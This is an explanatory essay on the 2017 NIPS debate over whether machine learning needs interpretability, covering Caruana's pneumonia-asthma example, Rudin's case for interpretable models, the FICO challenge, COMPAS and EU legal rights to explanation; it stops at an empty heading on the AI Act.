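# The legacy of the NIPS 2017 interpretability debate

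## The 2017 debate: what was argued and how it is remembered

On 7 December 2017, at a symposium in Long Beach, California, leading researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Researchers call the resulting program a model, and call it interpretable if people can follow how it reaches its output. Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that interpretability is necessary, while Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and was a professor at New York University, disagreed. The symposium was part of the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main meetings in the field, which was abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and has been abbreviated NeurIPS since.

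LeCun argued that thorough testing justifies relying on a model nobody understands. Caruana argued that testing misses some faults, which people can find only by looking at what the model has learned. The same disagreement has since come up in medicine, law and AI safety research, mostly among people who do not mention the debate.

### Black boxes and test sets

In a podcast that Microsoft Research (2018) released the following May, Caruana explained what makes a model hard to understand. A simple method such as linear regression multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each fact counts. A deep neural network may have hundreds of layers and tens or hundreds of millions of weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts using perhaps a million examples. A person could look at every weight and, with enough patience, do the whole calculation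 by hand, and still have no idea why it gives its answer, because its form does not suit human thinking. Such a model is a black box, and the 2017 debate was about black boxes of this kind. A model can also be a black box because it is secret. Caruana's example was a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and the courts have allowed its owner to keep its workings private.

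To check whether a black box works, developers usually hold back part of their data, called the test set, before training. They run the finished model on the test set and count the errors. Because the model wasn't trained on these cases, the count estimates how well it will do on new ones.

### The symposium and its speakers

Interest in interpretability was rising fast. Google researcher Been Kim told Axios for *The biggest AI stories of 2017* (2017) that this was the trend she most welcomed that year, and she cited the NIPS symposium and two workshops as signs of it. At one workshop, on safety-critical uses, Dario Amodei gave the talk listed as *Invited talk 6* (2017).

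The proceedings, Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues' *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list five organisers, two of whom, Caruana and Patrice Simard, also took part in the debate. The organisers were not neutral. In their abstract on the conference site, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wrote that for self-driving cars "straightforward black-box models will not suffice", because engineers need ways of understanding rare but serious mistakes. LeCun was therefore arguing against the premise of the event. The organisers also promised a moderated debate, with arguments on each side of topics chosen beforehand and questions after each argument, and announced a challenge to build explainable models.

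The official NIPS listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three debaters and misspells LeCun's name. A blog post from the following month, *now andy hear one* (2018), mentions four. The fourth was probably Kilian Weinberger, a machine learning researcher at Cornell University, who argued alongside LeCun against Caruana and Simard. The motion was essentially that interpretability is necessary for machine learning.

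LeCun had been sceptical in public before. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, he pointed out at a NIPS symposium in 2015 that models usually considered transparent, such as decision trees, are not necessarily so. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist, said there that the field needed a clearer definition of interpretability before it drew any conclusions.

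That complaint came back in 2017 in a short paper by Zachary Lipton, who sat on the symposium's other panel. "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!" takes its title from a line that defenders of interpretability like to use. Lipton shared their unease about handing decisions to machines but thought the line was a poor foundation for a field of research. He asked what exactly the doctor won't accept, what the doctor wants instead, and whether that is reasonable or even possible.

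### The testing argument

The best short written account of LeCun's case is a reader's comment under *now andy hear one*. As the commenter understood it, LeCun's main point was that "in the end it's testing that matters". LeCun reportedly compared machine learning with medicine, where drug developers test in stages, starting for instance with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug works so well that continuing would be pointless. He added that before 1970 people took aspirin without anyone knowing how it worked.

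Reconstructed from that account, the argument runs as follows:

1. What people need to know about a model, before they rely on it, is how often it fails and how badly.
2. Enough tests will measure this, whatever goes on inside the model.
3. The tests take place under the same conditions as the later use.
4. Doctors and regulators already accept this standard for drugs, where mistakes kill.
5. So people may rely on a well-tested model that nobody understands.

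The second premise has solid mathematics behind it. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases and testers draw *n* cases independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is small when *p* is large. Statisticians commonly use a 5% threshold, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n* the answer is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three thousand tests without a failure put it below 0.1%. Getting it below one in a million takes three million such tests, which is practical with photographs but difficult with patients.

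The testing argument is hard to dismiss because that derivation doesn't depend on what is inside the model. But the 3/*n* ceiling applies only to the average failure rate across all patients. If one patient in a hundred has a particular illness, 3,000 tests will include about 30 such patients, and no failures among those 30 shows only that the failure rate for that group is below about 10%.

The third premise is the weak one. The formula assumes that testers draw their cases from the conditions in which people will use the model, and that they can recognize a failure. The test results cannot establish this assumption, called the matching condition, so someone has to know from another source that it holds.

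Others have made the comparison with drugs at more length. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on whether AI will make medicine more humane, collects the examples that writers on medical AI rely on: aspirin, lithium (which psychiatrists have prescribed for half a century without being sure why it works), acetaminophen and penicillin. It treats the precedent as a powerful objection to giving up opaque AI altogether. That seems right, but the precedent supports little more than that. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute draws a stricter lesson. People can accept drugs they don't understand because the long approval process would very likely have exposed any hidden danger, so an AI system that cannot show how it reached its answers should be rigorously tested before anyone sells it. Testing a system on held-out data from a hospital's old records is a much weaker check than a drug approval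 process.

### The pneumonia case

According to the same commenter, Caruana answered that faults in the testing show up only if people can interpret the results. His example was a story about pneumonia and asthma. He had already used it to make his case in February 2017, when he spoke on *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) at a scientific meeting in Boston, and he told it in full to Microsoft Research in 2018.

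In the mid-1990s Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a neural network on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die. It was the most accurate model anyone could get from that data, but Caruana advised against using it on real patients. A friend at another university had been working on the same records with a method that produces readable rules, and one of the rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This alarmed the physicians on the project, who considered asthma a serious risk factor.

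They could also see where the rule came from. People with asthma watch their breathing and notice trouble early. They already have a doctor, so they are diagnosed sooner, and doctors treat them quickly and aggressively because they consider them high-risk. In the records, they died at almost half the rate of other patients. The pattern was real, but it reflected the care these patients had received. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have taken away the care that had kept them alive.

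Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network. Caruana assumed it was there because the network had learned from the same data, and he thought he could probably remove it. He was more afraid of other patterns the network might have learned that the rules had not revealed. When his group at Microsoft later trained an interpretable model on the same records, asthma again looked protective, and heart disease looked even more so, because those patients reach hospital even faster.

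An ordinary test set cannot catch this kind of error. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part, and both will contain asthmatics who received quick, intensive care. The model predicts that they will live, and in the test part they do live, so the test counts the prediction as correct. More records of the same kind only make the score more precise. What the model estimates is

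P(death | asthma, usual care)

whereas a doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs

P(death | asthma, sent home)

and the records contain few cases of the second sort, if any. Caruana made the same point in an interview with Sylvia, *Opening the "Black Box"*: where every patient follows the same protocol, the model sees only "one arm" of it, the one where things go right. Three thousand clean tests would limit the failure rate under usual care and would set no limit at all on failures after the model had changed the care.

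Whether the matching condition is met depends on how the model is used as well as on the data. Caruana gave the contrasting example of an insurance company that wants to know how much money to set aside for next year's bills. The insurer doesn't intervene in anyone's treatment, so the asthma pattern is true for its purposes and a test on old records is fair.

This weakens LeCun's argument less than it may seem, because a clinical trial is not a test set. In a trial, researchers would randomly assign some patients to care guided by the model and others to ordinary care, then compare deaths in the two groups. This tests the model in use, as the matching condition requires. Such a trial could expose the asthma error if it enrolled enough asthmatics and researchers counted their deaths separately. Without the separate count, the trial could look like a success even if the model harmed asthmatics.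 In an invented example, one patient in twenty has asthma, the model doubles their death rate from 5% to 10%, and better decisions lower everyone else's from 10% to 9%. Overall mortality then falls from 9.75% to 9.05%.

A trial also reveals the error through harm to patients. Testing in stages and stopping early limit how many are harmed, but the first evidence that asthmatics need urgent care would still come from asthmatics who got worse without it. Reading the rule harmed no one, but it worked because the physicians already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would have missed a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion, and a trial might have caught it. The hospital never used the network, so nobody knows how many patients it would have hurt.

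According to the commenter, LeCun conceded only that one has to be careful in testing. Caruana could fairly have asked how anyone knows what to be careful about. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher, came close to answering that question six years later in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Cho agreed with LeCun that interpretability is not necessary, arguing that doctors prescribe most drugs on the evidence of randomised trials, without knowing the exact mechanism, and that AI developers could do the same. But Cho still called interpretability extremely useful, because people who know a drug's mechanism can better guess which patients and conditions it will suit. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps in the situations that the tests did not cover.

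### How people remembered it

Most people who missed the debate first learned of it from a thread of summaries on Twitter. One of them was Dan Simpson, a statistician who posted *now andy hear one* on Andrew Gelman's widely read statistics blog on 3 January 2018. Simpson believed that nobody had recorded the event. He reproduced the tweet about drug trials, called LeCun's remark "provably false" and said a first course in statistical design would correct it.

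Commenters disagreed over whether LeCun had really described drug trials as trying things and hoping that not too many people die. One objected that trial designers plan for deaths and stop if there are too many. The commenter who had reported LeCun's argument replied that "Twitter is dangerous" and that LeCun had talked about the stages and about stopping. Someone else posted a link to a video. In a further reply, a commenter admitted the trouble with working from a "pull quote" but still argued that predictive AI had so far shown little of the design or the ethics that go into a clinical trial. This is the better objection because it applies LeCun's standard to his own field.

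Simpson's view of the main question was milder than his opening. Without an interpretable model, he wrote, you have no chance of checking whether a prediction makes sense, which is a serious loss where collecting new data is a scientific or human burden. Where data is freely available and practically endless, as in the game of Go, he saw no reason to bother with one. In terms of the 3/*n* rule, his view depended on how burdensome it is to make *n* large. He also attacked the organisers for an all-male line-up. This criticism was fair of the debate but not of the whole symposium, whose other panel, NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), included three women.

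A data scientist from industry also wrote about the debate in *My NIPS write up* and linked to a video of it. The write-up mentions the audience's excitement at seeing the "celebrities" on stage. It treats the debate and another talk that week as raising the same question of whether researchers need to understand their models or only to reduce the models' errors on new data.

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave the other talk two days before the debate, when he accepted the conference's Test of Time award for an older paper. He said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that the field had produced useful things without knowing why they worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good but so is inventing new methods, and that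 in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory. Aspirin would fit that pattern. The two disputes still differ, because Rahimi wanted to know why training methods work in general. Even a complete theory of training could leave a hospital not knowing what its own model had learned about asthma.

Attendees remembered Rahimi's talk more than the interpretability debate. David Abel's detailed conference notes, *NeurIPS 2017* (2017), list the talk among five highlights, which do not include the debate. *NIPS 2017*, another attendee's day-by-day account, also counts the talk and the exchange with LeCun among its highlights, but from the interpretability symposium it records only the explainability challenge. The attendee was moving between four simultaneous symposia, which may explain the omission as much as Rahimi's talk does. Rahimi was giving an award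 speech to the whole conference, and it included a one-word insult, so it was bound to be more widely remembered than a panel in one of four rooms.

Few sources refer to the debate by name. The two clearest are blog posts, Simpson's and the data scientist's write-up, and later research papers seem mostly not to mention it. Claims about its legacy should therefore distinguish three kinds of connection. Direct recall means that a source names the debate, as those two posts do. A shared link means that a source has people or events in common with it. For example, in the lecture *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* (2020), recorded in August 2019, Caruana, one of the debaters, warns that every data set has flaws, often ones that are hard to detect, which is the lesson of the pneumonia records. A parallel argument only makes the same point, as do Cho's remarks about drugs and the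 aspirin and lithium examples in *Data over dialogue*. These parallels are not evidence that LeCun influenced anybody, since medicine is the obvious place to look for useful things that nobody understood.

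## Whether interpretable models are less accurate, and Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

LeCun's testing argument matters most if interpretable models are less accurate. If an interpretable model predicted as well as a black box, a hospital could have both good test results and a model it understands, and would have little reason to settle for the test results alone. Many researchers believe that making a model easier to understand makes its predictions worse, a claim called the accuracy-interpretability trade-off.

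Although Caruana had defended interpretability in 2017, he accepted that interpretable models were often less accurate. In the abstract of a talk at a NeurIPS workshop a year later, he wrote that "often a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". The most accurate models were usually deep networks, or boosted trees and random forests, which both combine the answers of many decision trees. Models people could follow, such as logistic regression and short lists of rules, were usually less accurate. This limited the accuracy of the models a hospital could safely use. Caruana thought hospitals should accept the lower accuracy.

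Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replied in effect that interpretable models are often no less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she calls it a "myth" that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Taken literally, this is compatible with Caruana's claim that there is "often" one. They disagreed about how often, and perhaps about which models to compare. Caruana's abstract lists only simple models as intelligible, but he had also helped develop more flexible ones, which Rudin cites as interpretable.

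The main text of Rudin's paper does not mention the 2017 debate, but the two are indirectly connected. She cites two papers that Caruana co-wrote, presented an early version of her paper at the 2018 conference where he gave his talk, and relies on a competition that began on the day of the debate.

### Why the gap might be small

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns are meaningful to people, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that when such data is well prepared, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models. She criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The diagram is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

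Rudin's own evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair notes and from cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by seeing what a model had learned, correcting the data and retraining. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalled that a black box had recommended repairs that made no sense, whereas the power engineers could criticise the simple models and help to fix them. A benchmark with a fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit, which depends on having experts who can recognise a model's mistakes, as the physicians did with asthma.

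Rudin also has a theoretical argument that simple models can be accurate. For a given table of data, there may be many models that predict almost as well as the best one, a collection statisticians call the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. In 2018 Rudin only suspected that large sets were common. In August 2026 she told AIhub that she and her collaborators had several proofs that, when data is noisy, simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions. The intuition is that two people with identical entries in every column may behave differently, one repaying a loan and the other not. No model can predict both correctly, however complex, and the randomness also makes it hard to tell a good complex model from a good simple one.

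A good simple model may exist without anyone finding it. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) describe how their team at IBM built a small decision tree for a chip manufacturer whose engineers wanted a model they could read. With ordinary training, the tree performed worse than a neural network. The team narrowed the gap by using information from the network to train the tree, which improved its performance by about 13%. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but she thinks they are worth the effort when mistakes have serious consequences.

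### Three rules against 130 questions

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm, CORELS, produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
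3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, its rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Such a long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. If 1% of the entries contain one, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error.

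CORELS looks for the list of rules *f* that minimises

(1/*n*) × (number of the *n* training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*)

where size is the number of rules and λ is the price of each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. To take invented figures, a three-rule list with 35% errors scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38 and beats a ten-rule list with 31% errors, which scores 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41. So on the training data this method gives up some accuracy on purpose. Rudin's claim is that little or nothing is lost on new cases, and one reason it can be true is that longer lists tend to fit accidents of the training data that do not recur. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the exact minimum for the Florida data in under a minute.

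The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence against the trade-off, because COMPAS is a black box due to its secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin notes that according to its documentation it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and 130 questions don't make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show that a neural network would do no better. On whether more complex methods do better, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

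The rules also show that a readable model is not necessarily fair. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man of 18 to 20, including those with no earlier offence. But a defence lawyer can see this and object to it, which is impossible with a secret score.

### The FICO challenge

A fairer test came from a challenge that the organisers had announced for the 2017 symposium. NeurIPS's *Explainability challenge introduced* (2017) lists it in the programme. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on the day of the symposium. The conference pages do not name FICO, but the date matches and the names are nearly identical, so this was almost certainly the same challenge.

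FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications from homeowners for a line of credit, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain the predictions. About half the applicants fell that far behind, so guessing would be right about half the time.

Rudin's team at Duke entered a kind of additive model. In its basic form, an additive model computes a score

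*b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

where each *x* is one fact about the applicant, each *f* turns that fact into points, and *b* is a constant. In linear regression every *f* is a straight line. Here it can be a curve or a staircase, which lets the model capture more complicated effects. People can still read it one fact at a time, because the points for one fact do not depend on the others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, show the staircase for one of the 23 facts, an outside agency's risk estimate on which higher numbers are better. An applicant below 64 gets +1.799 points, one between 71 and 75 gets +0.269, and one above 80 gets −1.094.

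The Duke model estimates the risk of default in two stages. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and converts the points in each group into a probability of default. Then it weights the ten probabilities, adds them up and converts the total into a final probability. Where FICO required it, the team also constrained the model so that a worse record on certain facts could never lower the estimated risk.

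*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the entry with other models by training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this ten times. It reports accuracy and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen applicant who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

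| Model | Can people follow it? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| IBM's rules | Yes | 71.1% | 0.62 |

The top three are effectively tied, because accuracy varied by about two points from one test portion to another. How the team prepared the data mattered more. The two black boxes got their scores on the same stepped version of the data that Duke used for its own model. On the original numbers, the neural network reached only 68.4% and XGBoost 70.9%. Most of the skill was in choosing the steps, and after that the type of model hardly mattered, as Rudin's argument predicts for noisy data with meaningful columns. But this is a single data set, and the team that ran the comparison had an entry in it.

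IBM's entry won first prize with two rules of three conditions each. IBM reported an accuracy of 72%, and Rudin gave 71.8% in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models*, so the model was easy to read and only about two percentage points less accurate. Its AUC of 0.62 is harder to interpret. If a model only answers yes or no and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on payers. Here that average would be close to 0.71, so the 0.62 must come from some other way of ranking applicants, and the accuracy figures are the safer comparison.

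The prize is weak evidence of accuracy. According to Arya and colleagues, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to guess what each model would predict. Correct guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. A model with two short rules has an obvious advantage in this test.

In the abstract of *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, as posted by We Count, Rudin and Joanna Radin later wrote that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that "one team did not follow the rules" by submitting an interpretable model. It cannot be quite right that only one team did this, since IBM's winning entry was also interpretable. The rules may also have been looser than they suggested. In 2018 Chen and colleagues wrote that the guidelines asked for explanations but not necessarily for an interpretable model, which is not the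 same as requiring a black box. But Rudin and Radin were right about the expectations behind the contest. When FICO announced the results, it said the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", although the model that won first prize consisted of two rules.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

Even if interpretable models cost nothing, a company that already has a black box might prefer to keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin thinks this is a mistake. Her argument runs as follows:

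1. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.
2. If it were completely faithful, it would compute the same thing as the black box, and people could use it instead.
3. So an explanation that anyone still needs must be wrong in some cases.
4. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people cannot know whether the one in front of them is correct.
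5. So they cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

The reasoning is sound up to the third step, at least for explanations that try to imitate the whole model. The 10% figure measures how often the two models give different answers, which anyone who can run both can check. Explanations that give the same answer for a different reason are more dangerous. Rudin's example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. But COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model could not show what COMPAS was using, though she does not claim that COMPAS is fair.

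The last step of Rudin's argument doesn't follow, because a wrong explanation doesn't show that the black box itself is defective. Someone who relies on the black box because it was thoroughly tested, as LeCun recommended, still has that reason to rely on it. The argument does apply to people whose trust depends on the explanation, such as a judge who wants to know why a defendant counts as high-risk.

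A partly wrong explanation can also be useful for finding errors. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell a well-known example of a model that separated photographs of wolves and huskies perfectly. A post-hoc method revealed that the model was relying on snow in the background. This gave developers a suspicion they could check with pictures of wolves on grass, even if the method was wrong about some photographs. Rudin grants something similar about a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of machine. She says that even an explained black box would have exposed this. Caruana also said his 2018 talk would use intelligible models to study what a deep network had learned.

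The harm a wrong explanation does therefore depends on what people use it for. A developer misled by one wastes some time, but a prisoner may lose parole. Explanations can also make people trust a model more than they should. *Does making AI more accurate make it harder to understand*, advice from the business school INSEAD, recommends approximate explanations partly because they build trust. Arya and colleagues report that experts at a large company found about 80% of the explanations for a complaint-sorting model's mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method. But an explanation can seem reasonable without being faithful to the model. Rudin warned in her slides that explaining a black box gives it "unnecessary authority".

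### If the black box really is better

Rudin wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her critics ask what people should do if they come across one. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cannot explain itself but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Hinton had also argued, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, that neural networks are not unusual in being unable to explain themselves, because people recognise a handwritten number without being able to say how.

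Most people would presumably want the extra ten percentage points of a chance at a cure. But Hinton leaves out the option Rudin cares about, an interpretable AI that also cures 90%. He also takes the cure rate as given, which assumes that someone has tested the surgeon on patients like the one choosing. He does have a point, though, because surgery involves images and movement rather than a table with 23 columns, and Rudin has much less evidence there.

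The philosopher Alex John London made a fuller case for medicine in 2019. As Yoon and colleagues summarise it, he argued that repeated validation should come before interpretability, and that an interpretable model may even mislead. He also argued that people who demand interpretability overestimate how well doctors can explain their own decisions, which mix experience, habit and evidence with some knowledge of causes. Like LeCun, London relied on the comparison with drugs. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the force of that comparison but objects that patients want to take part in decisions about their treatment, and need reasons they can weigh to do so. Yoon and colleagues partly support London by distinguishing why a doctor recommends a treatment, which is mostly what patients want to know, from why the treatment works. A clinical trial can answer the first question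 without answering the second. But a doctor using a black box may know only that the model recommended the treatment.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several authors expect interpretability to make medical AI somewhat less accurate. *Data over dialogue* replies that preferring the accurate black box may be a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model that people can interpret may help patients more. This could happen if doctors ignore warnings they do not understand. As an invented example, suppose a black box catches 85% of emergencies and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, while an interpretable model catches 75% and doctors act on 95%. The black box leads to treatment in 68% of emergencies and the interpretable model in about 71%. With slightly different figures, the black box would lead to treatment in more emergencies.

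Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, consider a similar choice in intensive care. One model predicts cardiac arrest from five measurements with a known physiological role and catches 75% of cases. Another combines hundreds of measurements in ways nobody can interpret and catches 85%. Mangalam and Kiyono argue that such gaps often exist because nobody has put enough work into the interpretable model, and that urgency is a poor excuse when decades of physiological research are available. They say a black box should at least be probed systematically, for example by changing its inputs and checking its errors in different groups of patients. They would accept one only if serious attempts at an interpretable model had failed and the gain was substantial.

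This is sensible, but it brings them closer to LeCun than they may intend, since most of that probing is careful testing. Their example also leaves out false alarms. Doctors could make the five-measurement model catch 85% of cases by lowering the risk level at which it raises the alarm, so the drawback of choosing it might be extra false alarms rather than missed patients.

### Newer models and other kinds of data

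The tie in the FICO challenge dates from 2018, and models for tabular data have improved since. TabArena, a benchmark launched in 2025, compares such models on about fifty data sets. At its launch, the best performers were boosted trees, neural networks and models pretrained on many other tables, especially in combination, and people cannot follow how any of these work. But TabArena ranks models mainly by how often they beat each other, so a model that always won by a tiny margin would come first. The ranking is a reason to doubt that interpretable models match the best black boxes on every data set, but it doesn't show that the difference would matter to a bank or a hospital. In August 2026, Rudin still maintained that the data for loans, criminal risk and many health problems is too noisy for complex models to do better. For predictions of that kind, the gap is probably still small.

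The argument is harder to extend to data such as images and text. A single pixel or word means little alone, so a model has to work out its own meaningful features, and a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin's group has had some success with images. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples from the training photographs and adding up the similarities. The network was about as accurate as the black boxes the group based it on, and its explanation is the calculation it actually performs.

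Large language models are very different from credit models. A credit model answers one question from 23 facts, and people know roughly what a good reason for its answer would look like. A language model has to deal with almost any subject, and the noise in loan records doesn't show that a small model could do the same. Rudin told AIhub that researchers "currently have no idea" how to make language models interpretable, because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for them.

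## Legal demands for explanation

A bank can choose whether to rely on a black box or an interpretable model. Loan applicants have no say in that choice, and what explanation they can demand afterwards depends on the law.

In the week of the 2017 debate, Finale Doshi-Velez gave a talk titled *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (2017) at the workshop on safety-critical uses. The talk covered explanation as a way to hold the creators of AI systems legally accountable, and was also meant to start a discussion of how governments should regulate the field's work. Its abstract does not mention the debate, so the connection is that both took place at the same conference.

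The laws that require explanations at most parallel the arguments made in the debate. The US Congress wrote the duty to explain refused credit in the 1970s, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, so both came before the debate in December 2017. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, but there is no sign that the debate played a part in its right to explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes credit for calling for that right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

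### One refused loan

A law that demands "explanation" may be asking for reasons for one decision, for information about how a system works in general, or for a model that people can follow. An invented bank shows the difference. It refuses every applicant who scores below 60 on this table:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | None: 30; one: 15; more: 0 |
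| Debt as a share of yearly income | Under 20%: 30; 20% to 40%: 20; over 40%: 5 |
| Length of credit history | Over 10 years: 25; 3 to 10 years: 15; under 3 years: 5 |

An applicant with one late payment, debts of 45% of income and a 12-year history gets 15 + 5 + 25 = 45 points, and the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could give reasons for the decision by writing that the applicant's debts are too high and that a late payment also counted. It could give general information by writing that it scores everyone on payment record, debt and credit history and refuses low scores. Every applicant would get the same letter, so this one still wouldn't know which factor led to the refusal. If the law required a model people can follow, the bank would have to use something like this table and show it to the applicant. The applicant could then redo the sum and would notice if the bank had recorded 12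 years as 2.

A bank that uses a black-box model can easily supply the general letter, but it has no table to show. It can usually give reasons too, though it may need a post-hoc method to find them, and they may be wrong.

### The GDPR and the phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, part of the preamble, most clearly mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

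In 2017 legal scholars disagreed over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The explanation was mentioned in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, the legislators had left it out of Article 22 itself, and Article 15 seemed to promise only general information. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. On their view, a rejected loan applicant needs something closer to reasons than a general description of the system.

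The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked how the agency had reached her score, it said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment the phone company had acted on.

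The judges held that Article 15, read in light of the recital, does give "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. They reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. Wachter and colleagues were still right that Article 22 doesn't contain this right.

The Court did not require companies to use models that people can follow. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value, which is roughly what the bank's table contains. The judges replied that a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and that a company does not necessarily have to disclose its whole algorithm. But a company must still explain its system, however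 complex it is. This gives lenders some reason to prefer simple models, since a bank with a three-line table could comply by sending it.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation, called a counterfactual, avoids one of Rudin's objections. The bank can change a figure and run the model again, so the answer can be exactly right even for a black box. She still objects that counterfactuals leave too much out, and that the smallest useful change differs from person to person. The refused applicant could pass by reducing debt to 40% of income or by having no late payments, since either adds 15 points. If the bank truthfully mentioned only the late payment, the applicant might wait a year for it to drop off the record instead of paying off some debt.

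Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also said Austria could not keep a rule that normally put trade secrets ahead of a person's access to information.

The ruling also covers some lenders that don't leave the decision to a computer alone. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under a 2023 judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

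### The AI Act in December 2026

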